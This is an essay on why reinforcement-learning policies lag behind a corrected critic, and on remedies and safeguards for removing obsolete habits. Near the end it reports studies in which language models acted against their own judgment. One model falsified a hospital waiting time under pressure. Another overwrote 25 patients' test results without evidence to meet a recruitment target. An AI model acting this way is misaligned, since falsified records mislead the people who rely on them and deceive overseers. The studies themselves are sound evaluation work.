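Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, describe an algorithm, NORA, that resets its policy whenever its critic changes. They designed it to explore efficiently rather than to cope with changed rewards, but it has to solve a similar problem. NORA considers all the value functions that fit the data so far and gives each action the highest value that any of them allows, so actions it has rarely tried look promising. It keeps this critic until the critic fits new data badly. Then it computes a new critic, resets the policy to equal probabilities for all actions and trains it by mirror ascent.

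The critic changes rarely, so each change can be large and leave the policy far out of date. Tan and colleagues explain that the agent would otherwise have to "unlearn the policy" after each change. Their critic also estimates the reward under the best possible policy, not the current one, so a bad habit late in a task doesn't lower its estimate for a good first step.

The proof shows why resets cost little when they are rare. It bounds regret, here the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best policy. The main part of the bound that comes from the policy's learning is

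ηH³T + 2KH ln|A| / η

where η is the learning rate, H is the number of steps in an episode, |A| is the number of actions and K is the number of resets. The first term is the cost of taking large steps, and the other is the cost of starting again K times. The best choice of η makes the total

2H² √(2KT ln|A|)

The loss per episode is proportional to √(K/T), where K is the number of resets and T is the number of episodes. NORA resets its policy at most about dH log T times, where d measures the complexity of the learning problem. Going from a thousand episodes to a million only doubles log T, so the loss per episode keeps shrinking. If the algorithm reset its policy after every episode, K would equal T and the bound would not shrink as T grows.

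For the robot, a reset immediately raises the probability of going straight from 1% to 50% and the average reward from 0.505 to 0.75. The next exact update makes going straight the more likely route. The robot still needs 1,082 softmax-gradient updates to go straight 99% of the time, but it would need twice as many without the reset.

This works well because the robot has only two routes and no other learned behavior to lose. With 1,000 routes, a reset would give the best one a probability of 0.1%, less than it has now. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would lose its grammar along with the exploit after such a reset. It would choose tokens at random, so its chance of writing a particular ten-token answer would be 1 in 10⁵⁰.

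Tan and colleagues tested NORA on a small Tetris-like task that fits the theory. Its regret grew at the predicted rate, though it did slightly worse than an established method that chooses actions by value. In their experiments with neural networks, they first trained the policy on existing data and left out the resets. The paper therefore gives a good theoretical reason for resets but no evidence that they help a neural network.

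Resetting the policy also removes a fallback, since the robot's old policy at least got it into the room. If the critic wrongly gave the sealed window the highest value, a fresh policy trained on that critic would learn to go to the window and earn nothing. NORA can recover from this mistake because the failed trips become data that rule out the wrong value, but with a frozen critic the robot would keep returning to the window.

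### Keeping some of what the agent learned

How well an agent recovers from a reset depends on what it has stored outside the policy. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that periodic resets improved agents on a wide range of tasks. With small three-layer networks, even resetting the whole network worked. Performance recovered quickly because the agents kept their replay buffer, the memory of past experience that they train on. Periodically emptying the buffer badly hurt performance. The researchers suggest that the buffer serves as a model of the world, so an agent can forget its behavior without losing what it has learned about its surroundings.

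After a change in reward, a new critic can learn the outdated rewards still in the buffer, as the reward models of PlaNet and DreamerV2 did. The engineer can recalculate these rewards if only the reward rule has changed. But if the world has changed, for example because a locked door is now unlocked, the old records of the door are wrong and the engineer has to delete them. It is safer to keep the corrected critic and reset only the policy.

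A partial reset weakens the policy's preferences without erasing them. Suppose the engineer shrinks every preference by the same factor, and the robot also has a useful 20-step skill, with a 99% chance of getting each step right.

| Share of each preference kept | Remaining lag (updates) | Chance of getting all 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,082 | 82% |
| 75% | about 380 | 53% |
| 50% | about 144 | 15% |
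| 0% | 1 | about one in a million |

Shrinking the preferences by a quarter removes almost two-thirds of the lag, because the lag depends strongly on how rare the better action is. But it also makes the robot fail at the useful skill almost half the time. The engineer would do better to weaken only the preferences at the point where the robot picks a route. This is easy if the policy is a table, but a neural network stores both skills in shared parameters. Resetting only the network's last layers is a compromise that keeps its learned features but discards how it turned them into actions.

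Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy, keeps whatever the agent had learned by then. Under the old rewards, the robot took about 541 updates to go from fetching the key half the time to fetching it 99% of the time. It reached 90% after the first 67. Going back to that point would cut the lag from 1,082 updates to 133, but the robot would lose everything else it learned in the other 474. The engineer has to restore only the policy, because restoring the old critic as well would undo the correction.

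Rollback suits large models better than a full reset because the earlier checkpoint can already write and reason. In the iterated reward-model experiments described earlier, restarting from the original model worked best for a similar reason. But the checkpoint must predate the habit. If the model picked up the habit from the data it first learned to imitate, there may be no useful checkpoint to return to.

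### Values that training leaves unused

An engineer can also change how the agent turns values into actions, a step that researchers call policy extraction. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that this step often limits performance more than the learning of values does. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and collects no new experience. In 15,488 runs, they varied how much data they used for the values and for the policy, and compared three extraction methods:

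- Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage.
- Slope-following moves the policy's action in the direction in which the critic's value rises, with an added imitation term.
- Best-of-several sampling draws several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one the critic rates highest.

The table gives their scores for a simulated walking task. IQL estimates the value of the best actions in the recordings, and SARSA estimates the value of the recorded behavior.

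| Value learning | Weighted imitation | Slope-following | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |

Changing how the agent derived a policy from its learned values could double the score on this task, while changing how it learned those values made little difference. Following the critic's gradient matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. In one maze task with rare rewards, however, the value-learning method mattered more.

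Weighted imitation would work badly for the robot. If 99% of the recorded trips fetch the key and each recording is weighted by exp(α × advantage), the trained policy goes straight only 4% of the time at α = 3. For it to go straight more than half the time, α must be above 9.2, which is the same limit as for the reference penalty with 1/α in place of B. At α = 10, one straight trip counts as much as 148 key trips. Park and colleagues found that large values of α made the policy overfit because a few recordings dominated its training.

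They also found that agents often did worst in situations that their recordings did not cover. When agents went on to train on new experience, their actions often became more accurate only in the situations they now visited, and not in the recorded ones. One of their remedies leaves the policy alone and corrects each action as the agent takes it:

a ← a + β × slope of Q(s, a) with respect to a

Here β sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustment takes one extra line of code and improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested. It could help at an entrance where the robot no longer trains, if the critic is accurate there, but it cannot move a robot off a local peak.

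### Letting the critic choose at run time

Best-of-several sampling can jump between peaks because it compares whole actions instead of following a slope. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use it to take improvement out of policy training. They train the policy only to imitate recorded behavior, then freeze it. A separately trained critic picks among the actions the policy proposes. If an engineer corrects such a critic, the agent's choices can change at the next step.

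On 30 simulated tasks, this approach averaged 68% success, compared with 48% for an agent whose policy had trained with the same kind of critic. The table gives success rates for two groups of tasks, one in which a robot arm moves cubes and one in which it solves a button puzzle.

| Actions sampled at each step | Cubes, frozen imitation policy | Puzzle, frozen imitation policy | Puzzle, policy trained with the critic |
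|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 32% |
| 2 | 69% | 32% | 64% |
| 4 | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| 8 | 69% | 76% | 65% |
| 16 | 69% | 78% | 69% |
| 32 | 62% | 76% | 66% |

When the agent chose at random among 32 actions in the cube tasks, it succeeded only 7% of the time, so the gains come from the critic's choice. The last column is the most relevant to the correction lag because its policy had trained alongside its critic for a million steps. Letting the critic choose between two of that policy's actions still doubled the success rate, so the critic evidently had useful information that the policy wasn't using. The advantage of freezing the policy is less certain, because the best scores in the two puzzle columns are 78% and 72%, and results varied by 8 to 11 points between runs.

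Two samples are enough only when the policy often produces good actions. Lin and colleagues name this dependence on the policy as their method's main limitation, since the critic cannot choose an action that the policy never produces. The table applies the earlier batch formula to sets of samples.

| Probability of the better action | Included in 16 samples | Included in 256 samples | Samples needed for an even chance |
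|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 693 |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.03% | about 693,000 |

With 16 samples per trip, the robot would still fetch the key 85% of the time. It could avoid sampling by listing both routes and comparing their values, but a language model cannot list all possible responses.

More samples also give the critic's mistakes more chances to affect what the robot does. Suppose the robot's policy picks the sealed window once in a thousand trips, and the critic wrongly rates the window above both other routes. The robot goes to the window whenever it is among the samples. Its average reward rises from about 0.50 with one sample to 0.77 with 170, then falls. With 1,000 samples, the robot goes to the window on 63% of trips and earns 0.37, less than it earned from the habit alone. Lin and colleagues suggest a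 similar explanation for why results declined with more samples in their experiments. In two of their maze tasks, the imitation policy alone succeeded 13% and 8% of the time, and letting a simple Q-learning critic choose reduced both to zero.

In the tests, sampling 32 actions took about 40 times as much arithmetic as sampling one, but the delay stayed near half a millisecond because the computer processed the samples in parallel. To choose among 256 responses, a language model would have to write all of them in full, which takes roughly 256 times as much computation as writing one.

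Using the critic to choose actions at run time leaves the habit in the stored policy, so it returns if someone removes the critic to save computation. The engineer can prevent this by training the policy to imitate the chosen actions. If the critic chooses among 16 samples each time, one full round of this training raises the probability of going straight from 1% to 15%, and a second raises it to 92%, the same as a single choice among 256 samples. If the probability started at one in a million, it would take five rounds to pass 50%. In the first of those rounds, only about one chosen action in 62,500 would be the better one, so a much smaller training set would probably contain no examples of it.

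### Suppressing what the agent has just done

If the better action is too rare to appear among the samples, the agent has to explore. An entropy bonus or noise at the root of a planner's search makes rare actions more likely, but the habitual action usually remains the most likely. *EEPO* (2025) instead makes a language model less likely to repeat the responses it has just written.

The method works within GRPO. For each problem, the model writes four of its eight responses as usual. If the model's recent average entropy is below 0.3 nats, the method makes a temporary copy of the model and updates the copy once to make those four responses less likely, penalizing the most probable tokens most. The copy writes the other four responses. The original model then trains on all eight, and the method discards the copy.

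Suppose this update shrank the robot's preference gap from 4.6 to 1 in the copy. The copy would then go straight 27% of the time, so it would go straight on at least one of its four trips in 71% of groups, compared with 4% without suppression.

Seeing the better action more often makes progress steadier, but does not by itself make the average correction faster. To keep the update unbiased, the training rule weights each response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. A straight trip from the copy therefore counts only 4% as much as usual, since 0.01/0.27 is about 0.04. The average update stays roughly the same, but it comes from many small changes instead of a few large ones. If the better action started at one in a million, the softmax gradient would still need about 10 million updates. GRPO may gain more than this suggests, because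 suppression leaves fewer groups with identical rewards.

The method raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with a larger entropy bonus | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.7% | 35.9% | 38.3% |

Training took about as long as with ordinary GRPO, while raising the sampling temperature made training roughly 30% slower. Some benchmarks are so small that one problem changes the score by 3.3 points, so the exact margins are uncertain. The experiments kept the reward fixed, so they show that suppression helps a model find better answers, but they don't measure how quickly suppression ends an old habit.

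Suppression depends less on the critic than the other remedies do, because it pushes the agent away from recent behavior regardless of its value. The critic or grader still determines which new responses get reinforced, so if either overrates a bad response that the agent used to avoid, suppression will help the agent find it.

### Rolling back when entropy collapses

*Long-MDR* combines rollback with more exploration. Its rule for detecting a collapse compares running averages at update *u* with those from *w* updates earlier:

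H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

where H is the policy's entropy, *a* is the average score of its answers, and δ_H and δ_a are tolerances. When both conditions hold for several checks in a row, training returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse. It restores the policy and the optimizer, which stores momentum from recent updates. Training then continues with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced by a quarter.

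The researchers used this once, returning to step 20 and training again to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the model scored higher on validation questions than it had on the original path. This is encouraging, but it is one run in which they changed the bonus and the learning rate together. The number of tool-use rounds allowed may also matter a great deal, since the model scored 42.3% in the final validation test, which allowed 75, and 35.7% in a test that allowed 50. Repeating steps is also slow, because collecting the data for each one took about 25 minutes.

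This trigger would miss the robot's habit. The robot's entropy has long been low and steady, so there is no sharp fall to detect when the reward changes. But an engineer who corrects the reward knows when it changed and can roll back the policy at that moment. The trigger also depends on an accurate measure of performance. If a faulty grader keeps giving higher scores to an exploit, the score never levels off and the rollback never starts.

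### Why designers slow the policy down

The simplest remedy is to raise the policy's learning rate or update it more often. With an exact critic, a tenfold increase in β would cut the robot's lag from 1,082 updates to about 108. Designers often lower the rate or update the policy less often because the critic is still learning in ordinary training.

In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced TD3 partly to prevent a feedback loop. If the critic overrates a bad action, the policy moves towards that action, and the critic then uses the policy's new choices to estimate future rewards. In a simulated hopping task, they trained critics whose learning targets changed at different speeds. The critics' estimates all settled to similar values when the policy was fixed, but fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge when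 the policy also learned from them.

TD3 therefore updates its policy once for every two critic updates. The table gives average scores over ten runs with and without this delay.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without delayed policy updates |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,591 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 2,407 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 4,696 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 3,754 |

Delaying policy updates helped clearly in Hopper, somewhat in Ant and not at all in the other two environments, so it is a useful precaution but not a necessary one. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to make the critic more accurate, but warned that too few policy updates "would cripple learning."

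Once the critic is right, the reason for the delay mostly disappears. For a single choice like the robot's, an engineer can freeze the corrected critic and update the policy against it as many times as necessary. In a longer task, the engineer has to keep updating the critic as the policy's later choices change. If the frozen critic is wrong, the extra updates train the policy toward the wrong action just as fast.

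### Quick commitment to a bad action

Even with accurate rewards, fast learning from sampled actions can lock in a habit, as in the earlier example of natural policy gradient without a baseline. Mei and colleagues measure how quickly a learning rule settles on an action with the committal rate, κ. If an agent happens to take the same action at every update, the combined probability of all other actions after *t* updates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t^κ. The committal rate is 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient without a baseline, where the other actions' probabilities shrink exponentially.

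They prove that a learning rule can be guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate, κ, is at most 1 for every worse action. Above that limit, the agent may never try the best action again. For example, if the robot's chance of going straight fell as 0.01/t², it would have a 98% chance of never going straight. A low committal rate is not enough, since a rule that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

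An update rule can be fast and certain if it commits quickly to the best action and not to the others. Mei and colleagues show that natural policy gradient does this when its baseline lies between the rewards of the best and second-best actions. They treat such a baseline as outside information because an agent doesn't normally know those rewards, but an engineer can get them from a corrected action-value critic.

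For the robot, a baseline of 0.75 would work. Every key trip earns less than the baseline, which weakens the habit, and every straight trip earns more, which strengthens the better route. At β = 0.1, the preference gap would close within about 160 trips, even if the robot never went straight in that time. This avoids the long wait for rare straight trips without giving up the guarantee.

The method fails if errors in the critic put the baseline outside that range. Suppose the critic rates going straight at 1.6 instead of 1.0, and the engineer sets the baseline halfway between the two estimates, at 1.05. Both routes then yield less than the baseline, so the robot moves away from whichever route it has just taken and never settles. If the critic instead rates the routes at 0.2 and 0.6, the halfway point is 0.4. Both routes then yield more than the baseline, and the robot can settle permanently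 into the key habit.

An engineer who doesn't trust the critic enough to set such a baseline can train several copies of the agent and keep the best. Mei and colleagues prove that the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance that all of them fail. With natural policy gradient and no baseline, each copy of the robot has about a 19% chance of ever going straight again, so 15 copies give a 96% chance that at least one does. This takes 15 times as much training. The engineer also has to compare the copies by the reward they actually earn, because relying on a faulty critic's estimates could mean keeping the wrong one.

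## What a revaluation safeguard has to check

Engineers will use these remedies only if they know that the habit remains. In a revaluation safeguard, engineers regularly re-estimate the value of each means an agent uses, so that a means loses its value when it stops serving its end. After the manager removes the lock, the first revaluation should lower the value of fetching the key, and the robot should then stop fetching it.

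The first result does not guarantee the second, because the critic can be correct while the policy stays the same. If the engineers deploy the robot with frozen policy weights, refreshing its critic will not change its behavior. Park and colleagues tested a method that keeps training the policy after deployment, using a fixed critic and the situations the agent meets. Their method also keeps the new policy close to the old one, so it could preserve some of the robot's habit.

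### Three separate measurements

To find out whether behavior has changed, engineers have to measure whether the critic ranks the actions correctly, what probability the policy gives the obsolete action, and how often the agent takes it in full runs.

One way to check the critic's ranking is to start from one situation, try each action, let the policy continue and average the rewards. *Zero Collapse* (2026) reports a check of this kind on an agent that bids in simulated auctions. Bids just above a certain threshold were worth more than bids below it, but the critic ranked them lower. Average error can hide a reversal like this. Suppose the robot's key route is worth 0.5 and the door is worth 1. If the critic valued them at 0.76 and 0.74, each estimate would be off by only 0.26, but the ranking would be wrong. Estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 would each be off by 0.4, but the ranking would be right.

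Engineers can read the policy's probability directly at the point of choice. The preference gap shows progress earlier than a count of trips. After 500 softmax-gradient updates, the robot's gap has fallen from 4.6 to 3.9, although its trips look almost the same. Reliably telling a 1% chance of going straight from a 2% chance by counting would take roughly 2,300 trips at each check. With a language model, engineers can offer a fixed menu of actions and read the probability of each option's letter. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with moral dilemmas and also sampled 32 choices in each one.

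Full runs matter because small probabilities add up. An agent with a 1% chance of using the obsolete means at each of 100 choices will use it at least once in 63% of runs. The runs should also include situations that differ a good deal from those in retraining. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Retraining on only slightly varied situations may therefore leave a habit in place, and equally narrow tests would miss it.

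| Critic's ranking | Probability of the old means, where retrained | Use in full runs elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | High | High | The critic needs correcting first |
| Right | High | High | The policy is still in its correction lag |
| Right | Low | High | The correction has not spread |
| Wrong | Low | Low | Behavior is right for now, but more training could undo it |

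### A short protocol

The tests need comparisons, since a robot may pass the key cupboard for reasons unrelated to the old habit. Reblitz-Richardson paired every dilemma with a version that lacked the pressure to misbehave. Each model was also instructed to take the wrong action in the dilemmas, which showed whether the test could detect violations. For the robot, a control agent that never learned the habit can show how often a robot passes the cupboard without it, and the uncorrected policy can show whether the test detects the habit.

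1. Run every test on the uncorrected policy and confirm that the tests detect the habit.
2. Train a control agent on the new rewards alone until it makes the right choice 99% of the time, then run the same tests on it. For a large model, a checkpoint from before the habit is a cheaper starting point.
3. Correct the critic, check its ranking against measured rewards, and start counting policy updates.
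4. At regular intervals, record the preference gap and the use of the old means in full runs, with separate figures for situations inside and outside the retraining set.
5. Stop when the agent uses the old means no more than the control does, in both sets of situations, on several checks in a row.
6. Record the correction lag and the number of updates it took to reach the stopping point.

The engineers should also set a limit in advance, perhaps three times the lag they expect. If the agent reaches the limit without meeting the stopping rule, they can use a reset or let the critic choose actions at run time.

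A small test can show no failures even when the true failure rate is substantial. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on two versions of each of 40 workplace scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs out of 80, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate was still 8.8%, because the calculation treats the 40 scenarios, not the 80 runs, as the independent cases. By the same formula, engineers would need to test about 370 distinct situations and see no relapses to get the bound below 1%.

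### How often to re-estimate

Suppose the best route changes every 500 updates, the critic is right immediately after each change, and the policy has a 99% habit at each change. With mirror ascent, the lag is 92 updates, so the robot favors the obsolete route about 18% of the time (92/500). With the softmax gradient, the lag is 1,082 updates, so the next change always arrives before the robot has corrected for the last one.

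| Correction lag | Change every 500 updates | Every 2,500 | Every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 18% of the time on the obsolete means | 4% | 1% |
| 1,082 | Never catches up | 43% | 11% |

These figures hold only if the habit never exceeds 99%. Over 500 updates, mirror ascent moves the preference gap by 25, from 4.6 in favor of the key to 20.4 in favor of the door. Closing that gap takes 408 updates. If the better route switched every 500 updates, with the same advantage each time, the lag would alternate between 92 and 408 updates, and the robot would spend half its time on the outdated route. The stopping rule prevents this by ending policy training at 99%, which leaves a gap of only 4.6 to reverse next time.

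Refreshing the critic more often only shortens the wait before each revaluation. If the engineers re-estimate values every 100 updates, a change goes unnoticed for 50 updates on average. With a lag of 92 updates, the robot spends about 28% of its time on the obsolete means. Re-estimating every 10 updates reduces this to 19%, and no schedule can bring it below 18%. With a lag of 1,082 updates, the schedule makes no difference.

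The engineers should therefore base the schedule on the policy's lag. If they train only until the critic's error is small, they stop just as the correction lag begins. After each revaluation, they should allow at least as many policy updates as the recorded lag before expecting different behavior, and more if the new advantage is smaller or the better action is rarer than last time. To keep the obsolete share below 10%, changes have to be at least ten lags apart, which is 920 updates for mirror ascent and 10,820 for the softmax gradient. If circumstances change faster than that, the engineers need a faster way to change behavior, because updating the critic sooner won't help.

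### Disagreement as an alarm

An action-value critic also makes a cheap alarm possible. In each situation, the engineers can compute

D(s) = max Q(s, a) − Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

The disagreement, D, is the value of the critic's top-ranked action minus the average value of the actions the policy takes. While the door is locked, the robot's D is 0.01. It jumps to 0.495 when the engineers correct the critic, and falls to 0.005 once the robot goes straight 99% of the time. Unlike the critic's error, D stays high as long as the habit lasts. An agent with an entropy bonus will always have some disagreement, so the threshold for D should be based on the control agent's D.

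The alarm doesn't show which part is wrong. In CoinRun, the actor and critic disagreed, but both had learned the wrong goal. Training the actor to match the critic would have removed the disagreement without getting the agent to the coin.

It also fails when both parts are wrong in the same way. If nobody has corrected the robot's critic, D stays at 0.01 while the robot fetches a useless key. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) gives an example from simulated tumor treatment. A rule-based teacher cured the tumor, but a reinforcement learning agent had collapsed into treatment that did not. In 96% of the states along the teacher's successful course, the agent's critic rated the agent's own action above the teacher's. An alarm comparing those two ratings would rarely have gone off.

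Adding more critics or models gives limited protection against errors. *BCPPO* (2026) tested whether disagreement among several critics tracked their true error, found mixed results, and concludes that it can't claim this. Different models can also share mistakes. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems that pick an agent's next action from a list without writing out their reasoning. The 14 competent ones all chose wrongly in the same 141 situations, despite correctly answering every factual question about them. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number of such situations would have been zero.

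Engineers can catch a shared error only by measuring outcomes. If a policy almost never tries the alternative, they can force it to do so on, say, one trip in 1,000. While the door is still locked, the robot earns 1.0 less reward on each forced trip, which lowers its average reward by 0.001 per trip. Where a wrong action could do serious harm, the trials have to run in a simulator, and their results are only as reliable as the simulator.

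### A slow policy as protection

The lag can also protect good behavior from a bad critic. Suppose the robot has learned to go straight 99% of the time, and a fault makes the critic rate the key route 0.5 higher for 100 updates. The chance of fetching the key rises from 1% to 1.1% under the softmax gradient, but to 60% under mirror ascent.

A bad critic can make a policy worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists critic bias and overly large policy steps as likely causes when an agent's performance improves and then collapses. In the tumor experiments, a policy trained only to imitate the teacher did as well as the teacher when its observations were exact. The evidence from those experiments is consistent with a bad critic having worsened the reinforcement learning agent's policy. But training without a critic did not make the imitator safe in general. With slight noise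 in its observations, its cure rate fell to 5%, while the teacher still cured every case at twice that noise level.

A slow policy delays good corrections as much as bad ones. Its protection is also temporary, since small updates in the wrong direction still add up, as *Zero Collapse* points out about its auction agent. The delay helps only if someone uses it to check the critic. It is better to hold the policy fixed until the critic's ranking has passed a test against measured rewards, and then train the policy quickly. Engineers then choose how long the protection lasts, instead of having the learning rule determine it.

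### Habits that are cheap to keep

Some habits may not be worth correcting. If the robot will make only ten more trips, retraining it to save a few detours is a poor use of effort. Replanning at each step can also cost more than it saves. Li, Krishnan and Padman compared their fast systems with GPT-6.1, a reasoning model. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88% of situations, compared with 76% for a fast system called JEV, but cost about 70 times as much per decision.

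Many of the fast systems' mistakes were also minor. In a simulated household, 86% to 90% of wrong actions added at most one step to the task. But some mistakes were serious. In a cooking game, wrong actions made the task impossible to finish 6% of the time when the system had read the situation correctly, and 20% of the time when it had misread it.

Leaving a habit alone can therefore be the right decision, but to make it engineers need the results of full runs, including how much harm the worst cases do. They should also consider harms that the reward doesn't measure. A robot that carries a key it doesn't need loses little time, but it can also open other doors that the key fits. A habit that is harmless in one building may be harmful in another, so engineers should review the decision whenever the robot's circumstances change.

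### Agents that reason before they act

The most serious objection is that a language model that reasons at run time can often adapt without retraining. It can read that the door is unlocked, work out that the key is useless and go straight in. When told that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, the strong fast systems in Li, Krishnan and Padman's tests followed the new rules in 90% to 99% of situations, even without writing out any reasoning.

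The systems did much worse when they had to infer the new action from a changed fact. The researchers edited one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different response. Six of the systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but switched to the required response in only 22% to 72% of cases, depending on the system. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests telling an agent outright that a means is obsolete, as well as updating the facts that make it so.

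Written reasoning doesn't remove the problem, because a trained policy produces both the reasoning and the action, and training may not have made the action depend much on the reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to apply a standard formula for choosing between options with uncertain rewards. The model correctly calculated which option to choose 87% of the time, but in those cases it chose that option only 21% of the time and the best option it had already tried 58% of the time. Reinforcement learning made smaller versions of the model explore more, but slowly. The share of options that the smallest model tried fell over the first 10,000 updates and was 12 percentage points above its starting level only after 30,000.

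In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a newer reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, in a maze where it had to collect a key and pass through a locked door. They estimated its beliefs about the maze from its internal activity and its values from its choices. They then calculated how much less value each chosen action had than the best action under those beliefs, a measure close to the alarm D. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. These figures are uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new choices among four actions before reasoning and 45% after. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it anyway.

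The reasoning did affect the choice. When the researchers gave the model reasoning copied from a different decision, it mostly favored the action that went with the copied text. But its preferred action typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Inserting one sentence that recommended the runner-up changed the choice in every case where the model was less than 70% confident in the action it eventually took, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% confident. New information may therefore have less effect once the model has settled on the old means.

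Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that training determines how closely a model's actions follow its judgment. In one dilemma, Dana is a hospital administrator whose job depends on a bonus for short waiting times. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report the true average wait of 38 minutes, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its judgment in about one in five of the dilemmas that passed screening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a similar gap, but the test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base model. The models reasoned before judging but not before acting, which may account for part of the gap, though the gap was larger under pressure than without it.

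Reasoning before acting moved both models' actions closer to their judgments, but it did not always lead to a better outcome. In dilemmas where following a written approval rule would harm someone, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule, even though such a rule is a means of protecting people.

A model can also rationalize the wrong action in its reasoning. In one of Li, Fung and colleagues' scenarios, a model had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial and found only 30. It reasoned, without evidence, that 25 other patients' test results were probably data-entry errors, and overwrote them. An alarm that compared its reasoning with its action would have found no conflict. Li, Fung and colleagues also report that models often judged their own runs unethical afterwards, so asking again in a separate conversation can reveal a conflict that the original reasoning does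 not show.

The strongest reasoning models seem to have a smaller gap. In about 10% of situations, GPT-6.1 read the facts correctly but chose a different answer from the listed one. Many of those choices were just as good, including 96% of those in the cooking game. For such a model, an explicit instruction may correct most behavior at once, but engineers still have to check the model's behavior in full runs, because its stated choice is only indirect evidence of what it will do.

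Agents that keep notes between tasks can also lag behind a change, even when their weights stay the same. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested 20 models in 18 simulated workplace applications that changed without warning. When an agent's notes had been right before a change, they contained 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. One agent saved the new identifiers in its memory file but kept the old ones in an instructions file. Even agents whose notes held everything a request required failed to complete about 5% of requests in a matched comparison across two of the applications.
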